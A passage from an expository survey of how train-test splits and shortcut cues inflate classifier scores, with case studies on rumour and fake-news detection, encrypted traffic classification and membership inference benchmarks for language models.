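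Zubiaga and colleagues had already held out each event in their own experiments, and most of their classifiers learned little that applied to a new event. Labelling every tweet a rumour would give an F1 of 0.51 on their data, but the best classifier that judged each tweet separately reached only 0.43. A classifier that also used its own labels for earlier tweets about the same event reached 0.61. The order of rumours and confirmed reports seems to carry over to new events better than the words do.

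### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies include new events in their main evaluation. *C3T* (2026), which analyses how sentiment shifts in online conversations, reserves the 2014 Sydney siege for testing so that event names, hashtags and recurring claims can't leak from the training data. The training data include posts about the attack on Charlie Hebdo, which happened after the siege, so this kind of test can separate topics without being time-ordered. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) supplements a random split of Persian posts with a test on 449 posts about a single murder case. Other studies keep the older practice, such as *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026), which follows "the standard benchmark setting on PHEME and Weibo" instead of a time-based one.

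The choice of split can change which method looks best. In *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several older ones. Under a random split of merged Twitter 15 and 16 data, the best older method was BiGCN, which analyses how replies spread, with a macro-F1 of 0.754. MDE, which compares the emotions in posts and replies, scored 0.566. In tests on later posts, new events, another platform and another dataset, MDE generally did better than BiGCN, which came last among the methods that needed training on the rumour data. A method that gave a language model similar examples without retraining it was hardly affected by these changes.

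A time-ordered test can still measure something other than what its labels suggest. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) trains and tests a fake-news detector on PHEME's five events in chronological order, but it treats the rumours as fake news and the other tweets as real. By Khoo and colleagues' count, 1,008 of the 1,972 rumours turned out to be true.

Large language models add another difficulty because their pretraining data may already include a story's outcome before researchers split the dataset. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 fact-checked claims without any evidence, then repeated the test with the names masked. Recall for true claims fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, but accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because the model rejected more claims without the names and 68% of all the claims were false.

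Masking can also make a claim impossible to judge. In one case, all that remained was that some place had developed a vaccine against something. But a control model whose training ended before the outcomes were known changed in the opposite direction, which supports the view that Qwen3-14B used the names to recall outcomes. A time-ordered split of the claims wouldn't prevent this, because it controls only the examples researchers use for training, not the data used to pretrain the model.

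## Real and fake news, where a time-ordered split misses the shortcut

Rumour classifiers did badly on later posts because the names and phrases they had learned belonged to events that were over. A publisher's writing style lasts much longer, so a classifier that relies on it can do just as well on later articles. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found such a case in the ISOT corpus of real and fake news.

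ISOT contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Most date from 2016 and 2017. The labels are based on each article's source, not on a check of its content, so a classifier can get nearly every label right by telling Reuters from other publishers, without judging whether anything is true. Researchers still use the corpus. *Transforming Fake News* (2021) uses it because of its size and content, and *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) bases its experiments on it.

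### Three leaks

Verma first looked for giveaways that a researcher could simply remove, such as each article's subject field. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six others, including "left-news" and "Middle-east". A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000 for the fake class. *FakeSwarm* (2023), an earlier study of the same corpus, had dismissed the subjects as useless for telling real from fake news.

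The agency's name is almost as revealing. It appears in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, usually in an opening dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)". Labeling an article real if it contains the name, and fake otherwise, would be right 99.6% of the time. *FakeSwarm* describes removing this source information to make the dataset "as objective and unbiased as possible".

The third leak is the corpus's 6,251 duplicate articles, of which 6,026 are fake. When Verma split the uncleaned corpus at random, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

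The table shows how a logistic regression classifier scored after Verma removed duplicates, the agency's name, or both. The classifier used only titles and article text, so the subject field did not affect the scores.

| Articles | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.9935 | |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 | −0.70 |
| Without the agency's name | 0.9886 | −0.49 |
| Without either | 0.9814 | −1.21 |

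The score fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814, nearly tripling the gap to a perfect score. But 0.98 is still implausibly high for classifying news as real or fake from the text alone.

Verma trained a new classifier after each removal, so the small drop in score after removing the name shows how well other cues can replace it, not how much the original classifier relied on the name. Measuring that reliance would require removing the name from the test articles only, as in the newsgroup experiment.

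### Deleting the strongest words

The words with the largest weights in the cleaned corpus suggest what the classifier used in place of the name. "Said" and the days of the week point to real news, because agency reports attribute statements to people and give the day of an event. "Video", "featured", "image" and "getty" point to fake news, because they come from the captions and photo credits of web pages. All of these words reflect publishing habits that have no bearing on accuracy.

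To test whether a few such words accounted for the score, Verma deleted the ones with the largest weights, along with every two-word phrase containing them, and retrained the classifier.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The classifier lost only 5.5 points without its 1,000 strongest words, so even a long list of surface tokens doesn't account for the shortcut. Verma concludes that the classifier relies on house style, a publisher's characteristic wording and format, which shows up in too many words to filter out.

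The style is also easy to learn. F1 was 0.933 with only 543 training articles, 2% of the full training set, and 0.927 with headlines alone. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) checked ISOT independently by giving a classifier only the 40 most frequent words, after excluding common ones such as "the". It reached a macro-F1 of 91.8%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

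Some of what remains after the deletions probably reflects topic rather than style. Nearly half of the real articles are world news, while the subject labels suggest that most of the fake ones concern American politics. "Minister", one of the 20 strongest words, may mark an article about another country's government. Verma also ranked the words only once. Other words would have gained weight after the first deletions, so ranking them again at each step might have lowered the score faster.

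### Three splits of the same corpus

Verma then trained classifiers on the cleaned corpus under three splits, with the random split as the reference. The time-ordered split covered only the period that has both real and fake articles, with the earliest 70% used for training and the latest 20% for testing.

The topic-disjoint split is a group-disjoint split in which the groups are subjects. The classifier trained on real articles about American politics and fake ones from the three largest fake subjects. It was then tested on real articles about world news and fake ones from the three smallest. Such tests are uncommon. *SoK* (2023), a review of misinformation detection, reports that 42% of authors working on full-length articles trained and tested their classifiers on the same topics.

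The table gives the scores of the linear classifier that did best on the validation data, which are articles held back for choosing between models. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks articles from most to least likely to be fake. It is calculated by finding, for each fake article, the share of articles up to and including it that are fake, then averaging these shares. It is 1 if every fake article ranks above every real one. AUROC is again based on random pairs, here one fake article and one real one.

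| | Random | Time-ordered | Topic-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test articles | 7,766 | 7,361 | 11,024 |
| Share of fake articles | 46.1% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9964 | 0.9475 |
| AUROC | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 0.9872 |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9774 | 0.8067 |

Average precision fell by 0.3 points under the time-ordered split and by 5.2 points under the topic-disjoint one. A researcher who used only the time-ordered split would have concluded the classifier was almost perfect.

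Verma's explanation is that house style did not change within the period. Reuters journalists wrote "said" and named the day of the week both before and after the cut date, and the fake-news sites kept their captions and photo credits. The words therefore remained time-stable cues, as in the 90/80 example where the token keeps its link with the label. One of the network-traffic datasets in the next section gives a similar result. Verma inferred this stability from the scores, without comparing the wording of earlier and later articles. The explanation is still convincing, since publishers have little reason to change their use of the strongest words within two years.

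The topic-disjoint split doesn't remove the house-style shortcut either. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so no split can hold out their source. "Said" and "Wednesday" are therefore still useful in the test, which probably helps explain why average precision stayed as high as 0.9475. The drop may come largely from words tied to American politics, but Verma warns that the subject labels also reflect website section and collection time, so the split changes several things at once.

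### The prior-matched score

The 18-point drop in F1 under the topic-disjoint split is much larger than the 5-point drop in average precision. The share of fake articles also fell from 46.1% to 11.9%, which can lower F1 by itself. Verma therefore calculated a prior-matched score, which restores the class shares of the random split:

1. Keep the trained classifier and all its decisions on the topic-disjoint test set.
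2. Keep all the fake articles in that set, about 1,312.
3. Work out how many real articles would make the fake share 46.1%: 1,312 × (1 − 0.461) / 0.461 ≈ 1,534.
4. Draw that many at random from the 9,712 real articles and compute F1.
5. Repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

The prior-matched F1 was 0.943. The classifier's decisions had not changed, but there were fewer real articles for it to flag by mistake. It caught 95.0% of the fake articles, about 1,246, and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real ones. Reducing the number of real articles from 9,712 to 1,534 therefore cut false alarms from 531 to 84 and raised precision from 0.70 to 0.94. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) makes the same kind of adjustment with a formula instead of random draws.

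Verma attributes most of the 18.4-point drop to changed class shares and a misplaced threshold, the score above which the classifier labels an article fake. Restoring the class shares recovers 13.6 of those points. The best possible threshold, chosen using the test labels, would have raised F1 on the full topic-disjoint test from 0.807 to 0.889.

This account is right but easy to misread, because the changed shares would have done little harm on their own. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula that separates the classifier's error rates from the class shares:

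F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + FPR / r + 1)

TPR is the share of fake articles the classifier catches, FPR is the share of real articles it wrongly flags, and r is the number of fake articles per real article. Under the random split, TPR was 98.8% and FPR was 0.57%. Combining each TPR and FPR pair with each value of r gives four scores.

| Error rates | F1 with 46.1% fake | F1 with 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
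| From the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| From the topic-disjoint split | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Changing only the class shares lowers F1 by 1.8 points, and changing only the error rates lowers it by 4.7 to 4.8. Changing both lowers it by 18.4. False alarms became almost ten times as frequent, and they lower F1 far more when real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one. The time-ordered test supports this explanation. Its share of fake articles was just as low, but false alarms stayed rare and F1 fell by only 1.3 points. The prior-matched F1 for that test was 0.991, so the changed class shares can account for the entire drop.

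Williams shows that precision at any given recall depends on class shares, so average precision does too, although Verma treats it as unaffected. AUROC does not depend on class shares, and it also fell. A real article ranked above a fake one in about one pair in 2,000 under the random split and about one in 78 under the topic-disjoint split. Some of the loss therefore occurred because the classifier became worse at telling the two classes apart.

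### A larger model with a misleading validation score

A larger model could use more of an article's meaning and depend less on style. Verma tested this by training DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits.

| Split | Average precision, linear | Average precision, DistilBERT | Prior-matched F1, linear | Prior-matched F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
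| Random | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Time-ordered | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Topic-disjoint | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.943 | 0.689 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier under the random and time-ordered splits but much worse than it when the topics changed. Its topic-disjoint F1 was 0.259 before the adjustment for class shares. It caught almost every fake article but also labelled about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. The prior-matched F1 of 0.689 is also poor, because labelling every article fake would score 0.631 with the same class shares. The change of topics hurt its ranking of articles less than its labels, and the best possible threshold would have raised the unadjusted F1 to 0.802.

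This failure was not visible during training. DistilBERT's validation F1 for the topic-disjoint test was 0.9995, higher than for either of the other splits. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, so validation F1 measured how well the model had learned those subjects. Over five training runs, validation F1 averaged 0.9999 and test F1 averaged 0.258. A validation set on a different topic might have exposed the problem, but ISOT has only two subjects for real news, and the split uses one for training and the other for testing.

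A researcher choosing between the two models by their random-split, time-ordered or validation scores would have picked DistilBERT each time. Shifted tests can mislead in other tasks too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared rankings of question-answering models. Rankings on many datasets from outside the training distribution were a good indication of which models relied on shortcuts, but rankings on a poorly chosen dataset could be unrelated to this reliance and less informative than those from an ordinary test.

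Verma concludes that the larger model used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more efficiently. The corpus contains no false articles from Reuters, so training on it does little to discourage a rule based on source. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the larger transformers that avoided a shortcut could learn from examples where it failed, but ISOT has very few articles where house style points to the wrong label.

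The evidence on size is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from one larger model, trained without a search for better settings, and that model's average precision on the new topics varied widely between runs (mean 0.861, standard deviation 0.057). All five runs fell below the best linear classifier, but the best run (0.923) beat logistic regression (0.902). Logistic regression scored slightly lower than the other linear classifier on the random split as well as on the new topics, so for these two classifiers a lower random-split score did not go with greater robustness.

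The two models also received different versions of the text. Verma removed punctuation and digits for the linear classifiers but kept them for DistilBERT. Verma argues that this favours DistilBERT and so can't explain its worse result. But punctuation and digits can also carry traces of a publisher or topic, so they may have given DistilBERT more shortcuts to learn.

### Testing on other datasets

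To remove Reuters from the test altogether, Verma trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated individually. The test set has 1,267 statements, and 43.6% of them count as fake when the six ratings are reduced to two.

AUROC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the other linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT, where 0.5 is chance. With so few statements, the margin of error is about 0.03, so the classifiers probably did slightly better than guessing. All three were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement real, which is correct 56.4% of the time.

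This test changes the length and kind of text as well as the source. A LIAR statement has 18 words on average and an ISOT article 415, so the classifiers had far less text to work with. Every statement contained at least one word from the linear classifiers' vocabulary, so those classifiers always had some input, but the differences in length and kind could still have affected the results.

LIAR is also hard for classifiers trained on it. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine kinds of classifier on LIAR's own statements, and the most accurate got 62.4% right. Verma's linear classifier, which got 52.0% right, should therefore be compared with about 62%, not 99%. Thibault and colleagues find that more than a quarter of LIAR's statements may be impossible to judge as written, for instance because they omit the place or period they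 refer to. Verma's result is good evidence that the ISOT classifiers had learned little about truth that carries over to short claims. It is weaker evidence of how they would do on full articles from other publishers.

A dataset with many publishers allows a cleaner test, because researchers can hold out whole websites while keeping the kind of text the same. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, did this with NELA, a collection where each article takes its website's reliability label. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, was 96.9% accurate under a random split. When the training and test articles came from different websites, its accuracy averaged 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across five divisions of the sites. In tests on articles from each month of the following year, accuracy did not clearly decline as the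 gap in time grew.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced each website's real label with an arbitrary one and retrained RoBERTa under a random split. The labels now had nothing to do with reliability, so the model could succeed only by recognising websites. It was 95.0% accurate, less than two points below its score with the real labels.

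## Encrypted network traffic, where two datasets give opposite results

Network operators want to know which service a connection carries, for example to give video calls priority over software updates. Encryption hides the content, so a classifier has to use the sizes, directions and times of the packets, and the headers that routers need to deliver them. Researchers usually classify flows. A flow is the series of packets that a client and a server exchange over one connection.

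Some visible details can reveal a flow's label. A server's address may belong to a single service, and the server's name, such as a video site's domain, often travels unencrypted when a connection opens. If researchers recorded one application at a time, the recording session a flow came from also identifies the application.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested the same two classifiers on two public datasets under several splits. One is a neural network they designed. The other, AppScanner, from 2016, feeds 18 summary statistics of packet sizes to a random forest. Neither classifier received server addresses, server names or session identifiers. The table shows macro-F1.

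| Split | 5G, neural network | 5G, AppScanner | CESNET-QUIC22, neural network | CESNET-QUIC22, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Session-disjoint | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Time-ordered | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| Server-disjoint | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

On the 5G dataset, every alternative to the random split lowered the scores by more than 0.28. On CESNET-QUIC22, only the split that kept servers apart made a real difference. The paper gives two figures for the neural network's time-ordered score on 5G, 0.433 in its table of results and 0.391 in its text, without explaining the difference. Both figures are below the session-disjoint score.

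### How researchers collected the traffic

The 5G dataset has 75 recordings of 15 applications in six categories, including online games and video conferencing. The task was to identify the category. Each recording contains a single application, so identifying the recording is enough to identify the category. Under a random split, a classifier can therefore succeed by detecting the conditions of a recording, such as the connection speed that day.

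Even without identifiers, the packets contain information about which recording they came from. Sharma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the recording. These were 28 points more accurate than always guessing the most common recording when given the flow data, and 29 points more accurate when given the neural network's internal representation of each flow. They also penalised the network for retaining this information, but making the penalty 200 times stronger hardly changed the result.

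*CESNET-QUIC22* (Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues, 2023) describes four weeks of ordinary traffic recorded in late 2022 on the Czech research and education network, which serves about half a million people. The traffic uses QUIC, an encrypted protocol common on the web. Sharma and colleagues drew 400 flows per day from each of 18 categories and treated each day as a session. Knowing the day therefore leaves all 18 categories equally likely, so the classifier loses no useful information when it is trained and tested on different days.

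Keeping clients separate between the training and test sets also made no difference (the score was 0.779), although a third of the client addresses appeared on more than one day. Servers matter more because many host only one kind of service. If they stay in use all month, a time-ordered split leaves them in both sets, and their traffic patterns remain time-stable cues, like house style in the news corpus.

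The neural network's input didn't include server addresses, but packet sizes can reveal which server is in use. For example, a server sends a certificate at the start of a connection to prove its identity, and the certificate's length affects the sizes of the first packets.

Shortcuts may not explain all of the 0.19 loss under the server-disjoint split. If a service uses only a few servers, the split can put all of them in the test set, and the classifier has to categorise a service it did not see in training. Recognising familiar servers is also useful to an operator whose network will keep connecting to them. The random-split score is closer to what that operator would see on those servers, though the server-disjoint score is a better guide to performance on new ones.

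Sharma and colleagues conclude that the right split depends on how researchers collected the data. Their conclusion is convincing for these two datasets, but they acknowledge that two examples can't establish a general rule. The operator's case shows that the right split also depends on what the classifier is for.

### Applications missing from the 5G test

Several of the 15 applications have only one or two recordings, so keeping each recording whole can put all of an application's flows on one side of the split. In the session-disjoint split, six applications have no test examples. The game platform Roblox has 6,000 test flows but no training flows, so the classifier has to learn its category, virtual worlds, from only one other application. The score of 0.567 therefore reflects new applications as well as new sessions.

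Despite the missing applications, gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, reached 0.849 under the same split using 13 summary statistics per flow. Sharma and colleagues explain that the categories differ mainly in how much data they move, which the trees can use directly. When the task was to name the application instead, the same trees scored only 0.604. Some of the neural network's drop in score under the session-disjoint split therefore came from failing to use cues that were still available.

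The time-ordered split of the 5G data also keeps nearly every recording entirely in either the training or the test data, because a cut date can divide only the recordings in progress at that moment. The fall from 0.992 to 0.433 therefore includes most of the effect of separating sessions. The time-ordered result is 0.13 or 0.18 below the session-disjoint result, depending on which time-ordered figure is right. The recordings span five months, so new application versions or network conditions could explain this gap, but so could applications recorded mainly after the cut date.

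### Identifier probes

An identifier probe can reveal some of these problems before anyone trains the main classifier. The probe is a simple classifier trained on a single identifying field to measure how well that field alone predicts the label. Sharma and colleagues used a small decision tree for each field, which took seconds to train. In the table, the stricter split is session-disjoint for 5G and server-disjoint for CESNET-QUIC22.

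| Dataset | Field given to the probe | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | Recording session | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| 5G | Server address | 0.999 | 0.765 |
| CESNET-QUIC22 | Server address | 0.772 | 0.026 |
| CESNET-QUIC22 | Server name | 0.967 | 0.791 |

Their rule is to run a probe for every identifier under every candidate split, then choose the split under which all the probes score about the same as always predicting the most common class. They report that the rule selects a session-disjoint or time-ordered split for 5G and a server-disjoint split for CESNET-QUIC22.

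The rule, applied strictly, would reject both splits in the table. With 5G sessions kept apart, always predicting the most common class scores 0.056, but predicting from the server address still scores 0.765, probably because an application contacts many of the same servers in every recording. Predicting from the destination port alone, a number that helps direct traffic to the right program on a server, scores 0.598, slightly more than the neural network. A split that kept both sessions and servers apart would be a stricter test, but with so few recordings it might leave even more applications out of the training or test set.

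On CESNET-QUIC22, the server name stays predictive because the labels come from it. Luxemburk and colleagues assigned each flow to a service by matching its server name against lists of domains, which they compiled from the services' documentation, a lookup tool and their own inspection. One name can map to many addresses, so a split that keeps addresses apart can still put the same name in both the training and test sets. The name probe's high score therefore reflects how the researchers made the labels, and is not evidence that a classifier without access to the names has learned a shortcut.

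Sharma and colleagues treat the name probe's 0.967 as the ceiling for any classifier on this dataset. But the labels follow directly from the names, so a complete lookup table would score close to 1. The 0.033 shortfall probably reflects names absent from training or the small size of the tree. It isn't an estimate of label errors, which would require checking the domain lists against another record of the services.

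The session probe had to fail under the session-disjoint split, because none of the test sessions appeared in training. Its failure confirms only that the split separated the sessions, and two recordings of the same application may still share a device and a network. A high probe score also does not show that the main classifier relies on the field.

### Changes within a month and over a year

CESNET-QUIC22 covers only four weeks. When Sharma and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the data and tested on each of the last six days, macro-F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.791. They do not claim that this shows robustness, because six days is too short to show gradual change.

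*CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's services suddenly began to send certificates of a different size during those four weeks, and that an earlier classifier's performance dropped steeply. The time-ordered test by Sharma and colleagues may have missed this because the change came before their cut date, which would have put the new certificates in the training set. Their 18 broad categories may also be less sensitive to the change than the dataset's 102 individual services. And because they drew the same number of flows from each category every day, their test couldn't include any change in class priors.

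Hynek and colleagues also collected a year of traffic from 180 services on the same Czech network. They trained a separate neural network on each week and tested it on later weeks. Average accuracy was 97.2% on held-out flows from the training week, 96.3% a week later and 90.5% in the last test week, about two months after training. Testing only on a random split of the training week, or only on the following week, would have missed most of this decline.

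Accuracy fell steeply in March 2022, its largest drop of the year, because the operators had updated their recording software to cope with a surge of cyberattacks. The new version skipped retransmitted packets, which changed the recorded packet sequences. Without the operators' notes, a researcher could easily have blamed a change in the services' traffic. Hynek and colleagues recommend using the weeks before and after the update as two separate datasets.

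### Website traffic split by date

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, found a much larger effect of time in CSTNET, a dataset of encrypted traffic from 120 websites and applications recorded over about eleven months. They kept 89 classes with enough flows before and after the cut date, 6 May 2021, so missing classes can't explain the results. They grouped these classes into five service categories.

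Liu and colleagues compared their own model, SEROA, with three models that other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled traffic, mostly by hiding some of the bytes and training the model to fill them in. ET-BERT is based on BERT, YaTC on a model for images and NetMamba on a model for long sequences. Liu's team either trained all of a model's layers on the labelled flows or froze the pretrained layers and trained only a small classifier on top. The table shows macro-F1 in percent.

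| Model | All layers trained, random | All layers trained, time-ordered | Pretrained layers frozen, random | Pretrained layers frozen, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 93.9 | 74.6 | 55.1 | 50.0 |
| YaTC | 89.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| NetMamba | 90.4 | 74.5 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
| SEROA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 73.0 |

With all layers trained, the three older models scored about 90% or more under the random split and about 75% under the time-ordered split. With the pretrained layers frozen, they scored between 20% and 50% under the time-ordered split. Freezing the layers, rather than the time order, caused most of this further drop, because the frozen models did almost as badly under the random split. Pretraining had evidently given them few features that a small classifier could use.

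To check whether the traffic itself had changed, Liu and colleagues compared the values of each packet field in the training and test sets, separately for each category. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of a field's values in the training set, Q is its distribution in the test set and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = Σ P × log(P / M)

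The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have no values in common. If a field has one value in 80% of training flows and 20% of test flows, and a second value in the rest, the divergence is 0.28. Averaging over all fields gives a score D for each category under each split, and the drift for a category is

drift = D(time-ordered split) − D(random split)

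Subtracting the random-split score matters because some fields, such as session identifiers, differ in almost every flow and would look like drift under any split. Drift was positive for all five categories. As with the comparison of legal vocabulary within each label, a change in class shares can't explain this. But the measure weights every field equally, so it can't show which changes hurt the classifiers or whether the fields that changed were shortcuts.

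SEROA's pretraining offers a more direct test, because it discourages the model from using unstable fields. The model fills in only fields that Liu and colleagues consider stable, such as packet length. Pretraining also teaches it to ignore random changes to other fields and penalises it for retaining information about the recording date. With all layers trained, SEROA's split gap was 12 points, compared with 19 for ET-BERT, which has the same architecture.

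Removing the second and third components lowered the time-ordered score on the five categories from 82.2% to 81.2% but raised it on the original 89 classes from 72.1% to 74.7%. Those components helped more when the pretrained layers were frozen. These results give little support to the idea that date-specific cues caused most of the loss in fully trained models, though the components may not have removed all such cues.

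### Which packet fields the models used

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao and colleagues trained ET-BERT on the same CSTNET data to name the website from a single packet. They also changed individual packet fields, which gives direct evidence of what the model relied on. TCP, the protocol that carries this traffic, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point, so packets from one connection tend to have similar sequence and acknowledgment numbers. Their timestamps are also close together. Under a random split, a model can use these values to match a test packet to a training packet from the same connection and copy its label.

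| Test of ET-BERT on 120 websites | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Same model, with sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps randomised in the test set | 19.5% |
| Model retrained and tested without the information in these fields | 52.2% |
| Original fields, with each connection kept on one side | 28.0% |

The fall from 97.4% to 19.5% is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the model and the rest of each packet stayed the same. Retraining without the fields recovered part of the score. Accuracy was still 24 points higher than with connections kept apart, so other fields must also have helped the model match packets from the same connection. Starting from random instead of pretrained weights gave 97.1%, so pretraining contributed almost nothing to the original result.

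Even when no connection appears in both the training and test sets, the server's address remains a possible shortcut, and how much it matters depends on the dataset. Under this split, a random forest given selected header fields had a macro-F1 of 78.0% on the 120 websites, but 39.4% without addresses. On a dataset of 16 applications, removing addresses lowered the random forest's score by only about 9 points, from 81.1% to 72.4%.

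A follow-up by the same group shows that a time-ordered split can miss this reliance on addresses. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on older CSTNET packets, with a separate cut date for each website. Its macro-F1 was 61.4% on held-out packets from the training period and 59.4% on later ones. The score on the later packets fell to 9.5% after the researchers gave the servers and clients unfamiliar addresses, shifted the timestamps and recalculated the checksums, which are numbers used to detect transmission errors.

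The classifier scored 2 points lower on later packets, and another 50 points lower when these fields were changed in the same packets. The altered test is harsh, since few websites would change every address at once on the same network, but it resembles a move to another network or region, where the same site may use different servers. The score of 9.5% shows how heavily the classifier relied on the altered fields, but it doesn't predict performance on future traffic from the same place.

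This result also helps explain why Liu and colleagues found a larger effect of time on the same dataset. ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba normally remove or disguise addresses, so they can't use addresses that stay the same and may depend more on fields that change over the months. The studies also differ in their labels and cut dates, so a direct comparison would need one classifier trained with and without addresses under the same time-ordered split.

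The follow-up's program, ShortcutCatcher, searches for such fields automatically. It trains a classifier, takes the five fields the classifier uses most, and tries removing each one. It then permanently drops the field whose removal most improves accuracy on separate labelled data from different conditions, and repeats. On traffic from 27 Android applications, this raised macro-F1 under altered conditions from 17.3% to 26.5%.

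The search also found a shortcut that nobody had reported in that dataset. The TCP checksums were wrong, apparently because the recording devices left the calculation to their network hardware, and every packet in a connection had the same value. Since the dataset's creators had recorded one application after another, the checksums helped reveal the application. A researcher choosing identifiers to probe would probably not have thought of checksums. ShortcutCatcher could detect the problem only because the researchers had recalculated the checksums in the comparison data as a routine step after replacing the addresses.

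## Datasets whose classes come from different periods

Each class in the Android traffic had its own recording period, and in some text datasets the classes are years apart. If every example of one class dates from before 2017 and every example of the other from 2023 or later, a classifier can use the date as a shortcut, inferring it from names, events and years in the text. For example, a text that mentions ChatGPT must belong to the later class, whatever the labels mean.

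### Tests of what a language model trained on

Developers of large language models often keep their training data secret. A publisher may want to know whether a model was trained on its books, and a researcher whether it was trained on the questions in a test. A membership inference attack uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a text is a member, meaning that it was in the training data. The attack scores each text, for example by the model's average loss on it, and a low loss suggests that the text is a member.

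To evaluate a membership inference attack, researchers need some texts they know were in the model's training data (members) and some they know were not (non-members). They often take members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members.

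*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight benchmarks with "blind" classifiers, which use the texts but never the model. For WikiMIA and the first arXiv set below, the classifier uses only word counts, learning from 80% of the labelled texts and classifying the rest. For the other two sets, the classifiers look for years in citations or for rare words.

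| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017 | 2023 onwards | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Temporal arXiv | Before July 2020 | August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Before March 2023 | March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
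| arXiv, one month against one month | February 2023 | March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, counting words identified more than twice as many members as the best attack did. The margins on the first and last arXiv sets are small enough to be noise, but merely matching a blind classifier is no evidence that an attack detects membership. Even a one-month gap changes which words appear. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a tag for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

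The word-count classifier had one advantage on WikiMIA, because it was trained on labelled examples and the best published attack was not. But Das and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training, which predicts "member" if the latest date mentioned in a text is before 2023. This rule identified 52.3% of members, still more than the attack.

### Newer non-members make attacks look better

A blind classifier can show that a benchmark is solvable without any evidence of membership, but not that the published attacks solve it that way. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this more directly by changing the age of the non-members. They attacked the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a dataset with a held-out test set from the same sources and period.

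When members and non-members came from the same period, five attacks on the largest model had AUROCs between 0.516 and 0.579 on Wikipedia articles, barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues then replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The best attack's AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.796, and that of the simplest, which uses only the loss, rose from 0.516 to 0.680. In a similar test with arXiv papers from seven different months between August 2020 and June 2023, the attacks generally did better as the non-members got newer, although the model and its training data had not changed.

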